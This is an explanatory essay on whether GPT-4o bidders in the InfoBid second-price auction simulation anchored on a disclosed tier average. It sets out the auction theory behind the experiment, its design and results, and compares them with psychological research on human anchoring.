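# Do language-model bidders anchor on a disclosed average? The bidding evidence compared with human anchoring

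## Bidding when you do not know what the item is worth to you

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can act as bidders in an auction if a researcher describes the sale in writing and asks for an offer. Researchers run such simulations partly because advertising platforms keep their data private and live experiments on them are expensive. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) told some simulated bidders the average value of the item in their group. Many of them bid that average, which the paper attributed to the anchoring effect, in which a number influences a judgement more than the information it carries justifies. Whether the label fits depends on what a sensible bidder would have done in the same position, which auction theory can help to work out.

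### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This format is also called a Vickrey auction, after the economist William Vickrey.

Suppose three people want the same lamp. It is worth $80 to Anna, $60 to Boris and $30 to Chen. These figures are their valuations, the prices at which each would not mind whether they bought the lamp or went without it. If all three bid their valuations, Anna wins, pays $60 and is $20 better off. Boris and Chen pay nothing.

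Anna cannot do better by changing her $80 bid. She would still win and pay $60 if she bid $70 or $200, because her bid never sets the price she pays. Lowering her bid can only make her lose the lamp. If she bid $55, Boris would win and she would miss out on a $20 gain. Boris could win by bidding $90, but he would then pay Anna's bid of $80 for a lamp worth $60 to him.

The argument holds for any numbers. Call a bidder's valuation *v* and the highest rival bid *p*. The bidder gains *v* − *p* by winning and nothing by losing, so they want to win when *p* is below *v* and lose when *p* is above it. Bidding exactly *v* achieves both without knowing *p*. (If *p* equals *v*, winning and losing are both worth zero.) Brown University's lecture notes *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025) give essentially this proof. Economists call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as any other whatever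 the rivals do, so bidding one's own valuation, known as truthful bidding, is a dominant strategy.

In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids. If Anna bid the full $80 that the lamp is worth to her, she would gain nothing by winning. She would have to bid less, and how much less would depend on her guess about Boris's bid. In a second-price auction she doesn't need to guess, so an observer can infer fairly directly from a bid what the bidder thinks the item is worth.

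### When the valuation is unknown

Anna knew what the lamp was worth to her, but a bidder may be unsure of her own valuation. Suppose this bidder's valuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and she cannot find out which before the sale. Her expected valuation is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability, which is 0.5 in this case.

If the best rival bid is 0.4, winning brings her a gain of 0.4 half the time and a loss of 0.2 the other half, an average gain of 0.1. If the best rival bid is 0.6, she gains 0.2 or loses 0.4, an average loss of 0.1. She breaks even on average at a price of 0.5, her expected valuation. The earlier proof still holds when the expected valuation replaces *v*, so she should bid 0.5, even though the item is certainly not worth 0.5 to her.

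Emek, Feldman and colleagues (2012) prove in *Signaling Schemes for Revenue Maximization* that when a seller sends bidders partial information about the item, a bidder's dominant strategy is to bid the valuation she expects after receiving the message. This result rests on conditions that Sorokin (2026) sets out for an auction of this kind in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion*. The bidder must be risk-neutral, meaning that she cares about her average gain and not about how much her gains vary. Her rivals' bids must also contain no information about her own valuation beyond what she already knows.

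The right bid changes if the bidder is not risk-neutral. *On Risk Aversion in Auctions* (2026) shows that in a second-price auction with uncertain valuations, more risk-averse bidders bid lower. A higher bid mainly raises the chance of winning, which is a gamble, whereas losing is safe. A bidder who offers 0.45 in the example above may therefore dislike risk, and her low bid doesn't prove that she made an arithmetic mistake.

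The condition about rivals' bids fails when all the bidders are estimating the same unknown value. If several oil companies bid for one field, each with its own survey, a company that wins at a low price learns that the other surveys were discouraging. The expected valuation it worked out beforehand is then no longer the right bid. The lamp does not have this problem, because its worth to Boris has no bearing on its worth to Anna.

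A further assumption is that the bidder cannot investigate what the item is worth to her. Buyers of paintings can examine the ownership records or pay for an appraisal, and *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian, 2026) studies what happens when bidders do investigate. In that model, a bidder who has investigated still bids her expected valuation, updated with what she has learned.

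The simplest way to describe ignorance about a valuation between 0 and 1 is the uniform distribution, under which every value in the range is equally likely. Its expected value is the midpoint, 0.5. A bidder who learns only that her valuation lies between *a* and *b* should still treat every value between them as equally likely, so her expected valuation is (*a* + *b*)/2. This is 0.75 for the upper half of the range and 0.25 for the lower half.

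These figures are correct on average but nearly always differ from the bidder's actual valuation. A bidder with no information who bids 0.5 will be off by 0.25 on average, and learning which half of the range her valuation is in only reduces the average error to 0.125. A bid can therefore be far from the true valuation even when the bidder has not reasoned badly. Judging the reasoning requires comparing the bid with the best estimate available at the time.

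### What the seller knows, and what it passes on

In online advertising, the seller commonly knows better than the buyer what an item is worth to that buyer. The item is an impression, one showing of an advertisement to one visitor, and the seller is the publisher, the company that runs the website. The advertiser may know roughly who uses the site, but the publisher has much better information about who has just opened the page. Emek and colleagues give the example of an advertisement built on the surfing life of the Pacific coast, which may be worth most when shown to a Californian teenager, less when shown to a ten-year-old in Oregon, and less again when shown to older people who live far from the ocean.

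In *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information*, Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt (2026) list the kinds of facts involved: demographics, earlier purchases, browsing history and the content of the page. They also note that open exchanges for display advertising typically use first-price auctions, while closed platforms, where one company controls both the space and the sale, typically use second-price ones. The theory above therefore describes part of the industry.

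If a publisher discloses everything it knows, each bidder learns its exact valuation and, in a second-price auction, bids it. The publisher may earn more by withholding some information, as another example from Emek and colleagues shows. Suppose there are ten advertisers and ten equally likely types of visitor, and each advertiser values a different type at 1 and the other nine at 0. If the publisher reveals nothing, each advertiser has a one-in-ten chance of getting the type it wants, so all ten bid 0.1 and the price is 0.1. If the publisher reveals the type, one advertiser bids 1 and the others bid 0, so the price, which is the second-highest bid, is 0. If the publisher sorts the types into pairs and reveals only the pair, two advertisers each bid 0.5, and the price is 0.5.

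The kind of pooling relevant to the bidding evidence is grouping bidders by valuation and telling each one only its group, not its exact valuation. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) shows that, when all bidders face the same disclosure rule, the seller earns the most revenue by revealing low valuations and pooling high ones. Without pooling, a bidder with a high valuation usually faces weak competition and wins at a price well below what it would have paid. Pooling gives the top bidders the same expected valuation, so they make the same bid, and the winner has to pay it.

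For three bidders with uniform valuations, the rule is to reveal valuations below 0.25 and pool the rest. Each pooled bidder then expects a value of (0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.625, and bids that. Tian gives the average revenue as 283/512, about 0.55, against 0.50 under full disclosure. The gain is modest and may not carry over to real markets. Tunuguntla and colleagues report that most empirical studies find that richer targeting information raises publishers' revenue. Withholding information raises revenue when disclosure would leave too few serious rivals for each impression.

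A pooled bidder can work out its expected valuation only if it knows where its group begins. "You are in the high group" implies an expected valuation of 0.75 if the group is the upper half of the range and 0.9 if it is the top fifth. A bidder that isn't told the boundary has to guess it before estimating its valuation.

The seller can remove most of that difficulty by also disclosing the tier average, which is the mean valuation of all bidders in the same pooled group, including the bidder being told. Suppose four bidders fall in the high group, with valuations of 0.62, 0.71, 0.88 and 0.95. The seller tells each of them that the tier average is 0.79. Unlike the 0.75 that follows from the uniform distribution, this number depends on who is in the group, so it changes from one auction to the next. To calculate it, the seller must know every group member's valuation, an assumption that Emek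 and colleagues call somewhat less realistic.

The tier average is one example of a disclosed reference value, a number that a decision-maker receives before answering. Other examples are a list price and an earlier reviewer's score. It matters how informative such a number is about the quantity in question, and this varies greatly.

### A language model as a bidder

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program to place bids in an auction. The program sends the model a written prompt, reads a number out of the reply, and enters that number as the bid. A model used this way, with a role, a task, and a program that carries out its answers as actions, is called a language-model agent.

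Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) show what such a prompt contains in *Engineering Simplicity*. It gives the model an identity as one of three bidders, the auction rules, and the bidder's private valuation, and it requires a short plan followed by the bid. The program then computes the winner and the price. Truthful bidding is the benchmark, since the right bid is known in advance and does not depend on what the other two bidders do.

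Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose four models that still made mistakes, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Yin also used. All four bid too low on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30 where valuations ran from $0 to $49. More capable models already bid close to their valuations. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a bid shows what an item is worth to the bidder, because these agents were given their exact valuations and some still bid well away from them.

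When the agent does not know its valuation, the prompt also needs to ask for an estimate of it. Yin's bidders had to return an estimate of what the item was worth to them, along with a bid and a brief explanation. In theory a risk-neutral bidder bids its estimate, but in practice the two can differ. A bid of 0.70 might come from an estimate of 0.70 bid truthfully, or from an estimate of 0.75 lowered out of caution, and the bid alone does not show which. Researchers therefore need to look at the estimate to see whether a disclosed number has influenced the agent's judgement.

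An agent's stated reason for choosing 0.79 may be sensible and still be a poor guide to how the model arrived at the figure. Zhu and colleagues scored their agents' plans for signs of strategic understanding and compared the scores with the bids. Some changes to the prompt brought bids closer to the valuation without improving the plans, while others changed the plans without improving the bids.

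Suppose an agent in the high group learns that its tier average is 0.79, gives 0.79 as its estimate and bids 0.79. The number may have biased its judgement, as anchors bias people, or the agent may have drawn a sound inference from the best information it had.

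## The experiment: what GPT-4o bid when told the average

Yin built InfoBid to study how much publishers should tell advertisers about an impression. Language-model agents played the advertisers, and Yin compared disclosure rules by varying what the publisher told them. Most of the gaps in the evidence on anchoring exist because Yin did not design the experiment to test for it.

### Ten bidders and four cut-offs

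Each auction had ten bidders, all running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The program drew each bidder's valuation from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, sent each bidder a private message, and collected an estimate, a bid and a short explanation. It then applied the second-price rule. The seller set no reserve price (the minimum it would accept), so the highest bid always won. Yin ran 100 rounds of each configuration.

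Yin set the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 the model always picks the most probable next word, so the same prompt produces nearly the same answer every time. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but repeating a prompt adds little information.

In the pooled conditions, Yin split the bidders into a high tier and a low tier at a cut-off of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. With ten bidders, the high tier has two members on average at a cut-off of 0.8 and eight at 0.2.

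### What each bidder learned

A bidder received one of four kinds of message, which gave its exact valuation, only its tier, its tier and the tier average, or no information about its valuation. Yin did not tell the bidders the disclosure rule behind the message, so a bidder in the high tier did not know where the tier began.

That omission matters a lot for the tier-only message because the expected valuation in each tier depends on the cut-off. For a high-tier bidder, it is 0.6 when the cut-off is 0.2 and rises to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 at the three higher cut-offs. For a low-tier bidder, it is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at the same four cut-offs.

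Adding the tier average supplies most of the missing information. At a cut-off of 0.4, for instance, about six bidders share the high tier, and their average usually lies within about 0.07 of the expected 0.7. The average also changes from round to round because it depends on the valuations drawn. When a bidder is alone in its tier, the average equals its own valuation and so reveals it exactly. At a cut-off of 0.8, this happens to about 13% of high-tier bidders (0.8 to the ninth power, the chance that all nine rivals fall below the cut-off).

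### What they bid

Yin compares each bid with the bidder's own estimate. A bid equal to the estimate counts as truthful, a lower one as underbidding and a higher one as overbidding. Each bar in the chart covers 4,000 bids, from ten bidders over 100 rounds at each of four cut-offs.

Bidders who knew their exact valuations bid those amounts. Under random pooling, where the message gave no information about the bidder's valuation, every bid equalled the bidder's estimate. This 100% is the only exact share the text gives.

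The first of these results is a little surprising, because Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, also gave GPT-4o its exact valuation in a second-price auction, and only 30.7% of its bids came within 2% of that valuation. Most of the others were too low. The two experiments differ in prompt, temperature (0.5 against 0) and number of bidders, and nobody has isolated which difference is responsible. Perhaps having to write down an estimate next to the bid encouraged Yin's bidders to make the two match. Yin's full-disclosure condition still gives a clean baseline, because GPT-4o did not habitually underbid with this prompt.

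Bidding changed when bidders learned only their tier. Those in the pooled high tier tended to bid below their own estimates, and those in the pooled low tier tended to bid above theirs. The estimate in the high tier was constant at about 0.75.

Risk aversion lowers bids in both tiers, so it could explain the underbidding but not the overbidding. Both deviations run towards the middle of the scale, as would be expected if the bidder hedged between the message it received and the 0.5 it would bid without one. Yin did not test this explanation.

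The constant estimate of 0.75 is easier to explain. It is the right answer if the high tier is the upper half of the range, which is a natural guess for someone who doesn't know the boundary. The model ran at temperature 0 and received the same message, "high tier", in every round and at every cut-off. Unless the prompts differed in some other way, we would expect the same estimate each time, so the repeated estimates of 0.75 are effectively a single observation.

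An estimate of 0.75 was somewhat too high for high-tier bidders, whose valuations averaged 0.70 across the four cut-offs. Lower cut-offs put more bidders in the high tier, so these bidders came disproportionately from the rounds where the tier began at 0.2 or 0.4. A bidder who estimated 0.75 and bid 0.70 counts as an underbidder on Yin's measure, even though its bid was closer than its estimate to the average valuation.

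Once the message included the tier average, the gap between bids and estimates shrank. Bidders often took the average as their estimate and bid it. Yin also reproduces a more revealing explanation from a bidder that estimated its valuation at about 0.7 but bid its tier average, 0.661.

This bidder apparently had its own estimate but offered the disclosed average. If it expected the item to be worth 0.7, a risk-neutral bidder should have offered 0.7. The shortfall of 0.039 is small, but it shows that the average could influence the bid without fully replacing the estimate. The argument that a bidder with no better information may reasonably adopt the average does not cover this case. In its defence, the bidder may have trusted the average more than its own rough figure and carelessly reported the rough figure. Its explanation can't settle this, because such agents' stated plans match their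 bids only loosely.

### Revenue and welfare

Yin also recorded the seller's revenue and the welfare from each auction, measured as the winner's valuation. Welfare is highest when the item goes to the bidder who values it most. Yin describes the patterns without exact figures and finds the outcomes in line with economic theory, including the result by Bergemann and colleagues that a seller earns most by revealing low valuations and pooling high ones.

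The table shows what that theory predicts for Yin's set-up. It assumes that every bidder offers its expected valuation, that pooled bidders know the cut-off, that bidders outside the pool know their exact valuations, and that ties go to a random bidder.

| Disclosure | Average revenue | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Every valuation revealed | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Nothing revealed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High tier pooled, cut-off 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
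| High tier pooled, cut-off 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| High tier pooled, cut-off 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| High tier pooled, cut-off 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Low tier pooled, cut-off 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Low tier pooled, cut-off 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Low tier pooled, cut-off 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Low tier pooled, cut-off 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Pooling the low tier hardly matters at the first three cut-offs, because with ten bidders the two highest valuations are nearly always above the cut-off. Pooling the high tier costs the seller a lot when the cut-off is low, because it groups so many bidders together that the item goes to one of them almost at random, at a price that reflects their mediocre average valuation.

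Only one pooled rule beats full disclosure. Bergemann and colleagues show that the best cut-off depends on the number of bidders and leaves about two of them in the pool. For ten bidders with uniform valuations, their equation gives a cut-off of 0.807, so Yin's 0.8 is almost exactly optimal. But the gain over full disclosure is only about 0.007. The price in a single fully disclosed auction has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the average over 100 rounds has an error of roughly 0.011, which is larger than the gain. The experiment could show that pooling most of the bidders is a bad idea, but it was too small to confirm reliably that the best cut-off beats full disclosure, unless Yin reused the same valuations in every condition, which would remove part of the noise.

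The bidders' estimates also affect revenue. Suppose the seller pools valuations of 0.8 or more into a high tier, reveals the other valuations, and discloses no average. High-tier bidders who bid their estimate of 0.75 will lose to a rival who knows that its own valuation is 0.78, even though each of them values the item at 0.8 or more. When at least two bidders are in the high tier, the price is between 0.75 and 0.80, whereas theory predicts 0.90. With a cut-off of 0.2, bidders would instead overestimate their valuations. They would pay 0.75 when the tier's average is 0.6, and the seller would profit because they don't know the cut-off.

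Disclosing the average removes this distortion. If everyone in the high tier bids the tier average, the price equals that average whenever the tier has two or more members, and over many rounds it comes to the 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 that theory predicts. The behaviour Yin describes as anchoring would therefore move the simulated market towards the theoretical outcome. A program that copied any number it saw would produce the same prices, so they don't show that the bidders reasoned well. Revenue that agrees with auction theory is therefore no evidence for or against anchoring.

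### How Yin interprets the bids

Yin interprets the adoption of the average as the anchoring effect known from research on human judgement. In Yin's view, the bidders started from the disclosed number and failed to move away from it. Yin also connects the behaviour with social comparison, the human tendency to judge one's own position by looking at other people's. In the abstract, Yin describes the results as consistent with "both economic and social learning theories" and hopes that language models can serve as proxies for people in economic research.

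Social comparison fits the message better than anchoring in one respect. The tier average describes a group the bidder belongs to, which gives the bidder a reason to move towards it, whereas the numbers in the classic anchoring experiments give no such reason. But a bidder could follow the average because it is informative or in order to conform. Yin's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same bid.

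Yin found that the bidders explained their bids by discussing what the item might be worth to them, not what the other nine were likely to offer. Ignoring rivals does not put a bidder at a disadvantage in a second-price auction, and a bidder that understood the rule perfectly could do the same. We therefore can't tell from the explanations whether GPT-4o understood the auction or simply never considered its rivals.

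### What the experiment did not measure

Yin reports that bidders adopted the average in "numerous instances", but the paper does not give the share of bidders who did so, a breakdown by tier or cut-off, or the typical distance between estimate and average. Readers therefore cannot tell whether nearly all bidders adopted the average or just enough to be noticed in a sample of explanations.

The published measure compares the bid with the estimate, but anchoring, if it occurred, would show up mainly in the estimate itself, so the measure can't settle whether the bidder anchored. The table below compares the bidder from Yin's paper with two invented bidders who received the same tier average of 0.661.

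| Bidder | Estimate | Bid | Bid minus estimate | Estimate minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the average (invented) | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the average (invented) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Reported by Yin | about 0.7 | 0.661 | about −0.039 | about 0.039 |

The first two bidders responded to the average in opposite ways, yet both count as truthful. The third counts as an underbidder, although its estimate is closer to the average than that of the bidder who ignored it. Yin reports that deviations became smaller after the average was added, but this measure can't distinguish bidders who copied the number from bidders who ignored it and bid more confidently. The explanations favour copying.

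It would be more useful to know how far the average moved the estimate. That requires knowing what the bidder would have estimated without the average, and the tier-only condition offers a rough substitute. If the bidder in Yin's example would otherwise have estimated 0.75, like the high-tier bidders who received no average, then its estimate of about 0.7 was a little over half of the way from 0.75 to the average of 0.661, and its bid was all of the way there. Yin's records should allow the same calculation for thousands of bidders, because the program stored an estimate for each one, but the paper doesn't report it.

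Even with perfect records, the experiment couldn't show whether bidders anchored on the tier average. A test for anchoring has to vary how informative the number is, and Yin varied only whether bidders saw it. The tier average was always true and informative. No condition gave bidders a number that was irrelevant to their valuation, such as the average from an unrelated auction or a random figure described as random. If a bidder adopted the tier average, we therefore can't tell whether it would have used an irrelevant number just as readily.

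The sample is also less varied than one might expect from 4,000 bids per bar. All the bids came from one model at one temperature, and the tier-only condition probably used close to a single prompt for each tier. The prompts varied more in the condition with the average, because each round gave the model a new number.

### An old model and no replication

GPT-4o was ten months old when Yin's paper appeared in March 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT the following month, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Developers can use it until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI will shut down the remaining versions. After that, researchers outside the company will not be able to rerun the experiment on the original model through the standard service.

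No replication of InfoBid with a newer model appears to have been published, but there is reason to expect that the results would be at least partly different. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, a later model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its valuation when that valuation was known. A model of that kind might well close the gap between estimate and bid that Yin saw in the pooled tiers. Whether it would also stop adopting the average depends on whether adopting it was an error.

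The nearest recent work, *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), varied what ten newer models learned before trading with one another. The agents always knew their own valuations and received information about the other side's, so the study does not repeat Yin's test. It does show that a result about disclosure transfers poorly from one model to another. In one of its markets, two agents exchanged goods, and each learned either how the other ranked the goods or exactly what they were worth to it. Giving agents the exact values instead of the rankings lowered total gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol, but raised them from 68.9% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as the replacement for GPT-4o.

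## Anchoring in human judgement: what it is and how strong it is

Yin took the word "anchoring" from psychology, where it has more than one meaning. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article on the mental shortcuts behind everyday estimates, Tversky and Kahneman observed that people often start from an initial value and adjust it. People tend to adjust too little, so "different starting points yield different estimates, which are biased toward the initial values". Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. The initial value, which psychologists now call the anchor, may come from the wording of a question or from a person's own unfinished calculation.

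Fifty years of experiments have confirmed that people's estimates move towards numbers they have just considered, as this definition says. Psychologists still dispute the definition's explanation, that people start at the number and stop adjusting too soon.

### The classic experiments

In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

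The result of a spin is unrelated to the membership of the United Nations, so it should not have influenced anyone's estimate. A number that carries no information about the quantity being estimated is called an uninformative anchor.

The other demonstration used no outside number. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the other saw the same numbers in descending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the calculation, so people presumably multiply the first few terms and guess upwards from there. The first four terms give 24 in ascending order and 1,680 in descending order. The median estimates were 512 and 2,250, both higher than these partial results but far below the correct answer of 40,320.

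The United Nations question still produces an anchoring effect. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, asked whether the United Nations had more or fewer than 12 African countries, or more or fewer than 65, and then asked for the number. The average answer was 26.4 after the low anchor and 48.2 after the high one. The true number is 54, so the high anchor brought people closer to it. An anchor can improve an estimate by luck, so an answer's accuracy doesn't show whether the person anchored.

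### The anchoring index

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to compare the size of anchoring effects across questions with different units, such as miles, people and feet. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds classic experiments to test simulated participants, 53 of the 156 Berkeley students in the study estimated 15 quantities without seeing any anchor and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of the estimates for each quantity as its low and high anchors. The other 103 students judged whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors and then gave their own estimate.

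The anchoring index compares how far the estimates moved with how far apart the anchors were:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 300 miles after the low anchor and 1,500 miles after the high one. The medians differ by 1,200 miles and the anchors by 1,930, so the index is 0.62. Students who saw no anchor gave a median of 800 miles. The low anchor lowered that median by 500 of the 730 miles between it and the anchor, and the high anchor raised it by 700 of the 1,200 miles.

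*Fooling with facts* (2019) reports that Jacowitz and Kahneman's index averaged 0.49 over all 15 quantities, so the typical student moved about halfway to the anchor. The same formula gives 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment (the 20-point difference between the estimates divided by the 55-point difference between the anchors).

The index measures how far people moved, but not how far they should have moved. In *Fooling with facts*, an online experiment that collected 13,000 predictions, people received numerical hints and the average index was 0.61. The paper attributes this high figure partly to the hints appearing somewhat relevant, and most of them did contain information about past values of the outcome. A forecaster who knows last year's figure should use it, so some of the 0.61 presumably reflected good forecasting.

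### A narrow sense and a loose one

People use the word anchoring in two ways. In the loose sense, someone anchors whenever they rely on a number they have seen. In the narrow sense, they anchor only if the number moves their answer further than the information in it justifies. A random number, such as one from a wheel of fortune, justifies no movement, so relying on it is anchoring in both senses. Relying on a number that carries information is anchoring in the loose sense but may not be in the narrow one.

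Suppose Dana has to guess how many pages an unseen book has. A librarian tells her that the books on its shelf average 320 pages, and she answers 320. She has anchored completely in the loose sense but not at all in the narrow sense, because she has no reason to think this book is longer or shorter than the others. Now suppose she would have guessed 250, but she draws the number 320 out of a hat and answers 270. This is anchoring in the narrow sense, although her guess moved only 20 pages. Copying the librarian's average would also have been a mistake if she had held the book and noticed that it was thin.

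Courts provide a harder example. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes judges who gave different sentences depending on whether they had considered a demand for 34 months or for 12. They clearly anchored in the loose sense, but whether they did in the narrow sense depends on where the demand came from. An experienced prosecutor who has studied the case may have noticed something the judge missed, so a careful judge could reasonably move a little towards the prosecutor's figure. The judge would have no good reason to move towards a figure from somebody who knew neither the case nor the law.

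Researchers often count both kinds of reliance as anchoring. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collects the results of many experiments and records how each one presented its anchor. Some anchors were explicitly random, some came without an explanation, and some were relevant to the question. Its example of a relevant anchor is telling people that the television was invented in 1900 before asking when the telephone was invented, and it would be odd to ignore that date.

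Even the classic figure of 0.49 is ambiguous. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that Jacowitz and Kahneman do not disclose whether they told the students that the anchors were random. A student who is asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles may suspect that the true length is near 2,000, and it is in fact a little over 2,300. The same reasoning leads to a very wrong estimate when the question mentions 70 miles, but the student cannot know that the researcher picked that number to mislead.

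In the loose sense, any of Yin's bidders that adopted the tier average anchored by definition, whether or not its judgement was sound. The narrow sense requires a correct-inference benchmark, the estimate that probability theory gives from the available information, and counts only movement beyond that benchmark as bias. From here on, I use "anchoring effect" in the narrow sense, except where psychologists' own results do not establish the benchmark.

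### Why estimates end up near the anchor

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring, and they disagree about when the effect should grow or disappear.

The oldest explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. Epley and Gilovich turned Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion into a step-by-step model. A person checks whether the starting value is plausible and, if it isn't, keeps adjusting and checking until they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, knowing that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. If anything from −35°C to −15°C seems plausible to them, they will stop at about −15°C. Had they started from −60°C, they would have stopped at about −35°C.

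On this account, people who are rushed or distracted should stay closer to the anchor, and people who try harder should move further away. Epley and Gilovich originally applied the model only to starting values that people come up with themselves, like the 0°C. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argued from experiments on accuracy motivation that people also make an effort to adjust away from numbers that others give them. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people also stop early because they avoid adjustments that feel extreme.

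Röseler and Incerti's team tested the prediction about time pressure in four preregistered experiments with 898 people (they published their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data). Time pressure made no detectable difference to anchoring in any of them, and the average correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02. The first experiment is weak evidence, because people with a two-minute limit did not report feeling more hurried than people without one. The fourth is more convincing, because a seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds.

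Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the model, though they still think some kind of adjustment is the most promising idea. For example, people might move back and forth instead of steadily away from the anchor. By contrast, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that extra mental load strengthened anchoring, and its overall results fit adjustment fairly well. Distraction therefore seems to strengthen anchoring even if haste does not, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

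This dispute bears on Yin's interpretation, because Yin explained the bids by insufficient adjustment. Even for people, that account is in some trouble.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different explanation, selective accessibility. In their account, people asked whether the Mississippi is longer than 2,000 miles consider whether it could be that long. This brings to mind facts that fit a very long river, such as the number of states it passes through, and those facts are still in mind when they make their own estimate. The theory predicts that considering an anchor makes facts or examples that match it easier to recall. Experiments by Bahník (2021) and by Harris and colleagues (2019) contradicted the theory, and Röseler and Incerti's team regard it as falsified. The metastudy's results also fit adjustment better than selective accessibility.

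According to Frederick and Mochon's scale distortion theory, an anchor changes how people use numbers without changing their beliefs about the object. Someone who has just thought about the weight of a small animal may feel that 1,000 pounds is enormous, and so give a lower figure for a giraffe even though their idea of the giraffe's size hasn't changed. If this is right, the effect should appear when the anchor and the answer share a scale, and vanish when people express their judgement another way, such as by naming another animal of about the same weight.

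People may also treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, a person who asks "Is it more than 2,000 miles?" usually has a reason for choosing 2,000. Listeners who assume this will move towards the number, and they will move further the more relevant it seems. On this account, a visibly random number should have no effect. The results for Chicago in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment suggest that hints play some part. The high anchor for the city's population was 5 million, chosen so that only about 15% of the unanchored students had guessed more. The median guess among students who saw the anchor was 5.05 million, so at least half of them guessed above 5 million. If they had started at the anchor and adjusted towards what they would otherwise have believed, most should have ended up below it.

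Taking the anchor as a hint does not fully explain the effect, though. Chapman and Johnson (1999) used digits from people's social security numbers as anchors and afterwards asked whether the numbers had been informative. About 34% said yes. The link between digits and answers was about a quarter as strong among these people as among the others. If taking the digits as a hint had caused the effect, the link should have been strongest among those who found them informative.

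Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues accept that people adjust too little but deny that this is irrational. Thinking takes time, and each further step of adjustment improves the estimate by less than the step before. Suppose a person's anchor is 40 points from the answer they would reach with unlimited time, and each step halves the remaining distance. The first four steps gain 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 points. If the effort of a step is worth 3 points of accuracy to them, they should stop after three steps, 5 points short. If it is worth 8 points, they should stop after two, 10 points short. Removing the remaining error, which looks like a bias, would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth.

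This theory predicts more anchoring when people lose more by taking longer to answer, and Lieder and colleagues found that pattern in experiments. Röseler and Incerti's team object that the task differed so much from the usual anchoring tasks that it is hard to tell whether the effect was anchoring. The theory also implies that a person can fall short of the correct-inference benchmark and still be using their time sensibly, because the benchmark ignores the time that thinking takes.

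### How large and how reliable the effect is

Other laboratories have reproduced anchoring, unlike a number of well-known findings that psychologists have had to abandon. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) tried to reproduce 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. To test anchoring, they used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's (1995) questions with the same anchors. The table gives the anchoring index for each question, calculated from the published medians for the 1995 study and from average estimates for Many Labs.

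| Quantity | Low and high anchor | Index, 1995 | Index, Many Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2,000 and 45,500 feet | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| San Francisco to New York | 1,500 and 6,000 miles | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The effect appears in all four questions, but each time it is smaller than in 1995. Some shrinkage was likely, since three of the four questions had produced unusually large effects in 1995, and such results tend to be partly luck. The procedure also differed, because Many Labs told people that Everest was higher than 2,000 feet instead of asking them whether it was. That statement is true, so it gave people a little information about the mountain's height.

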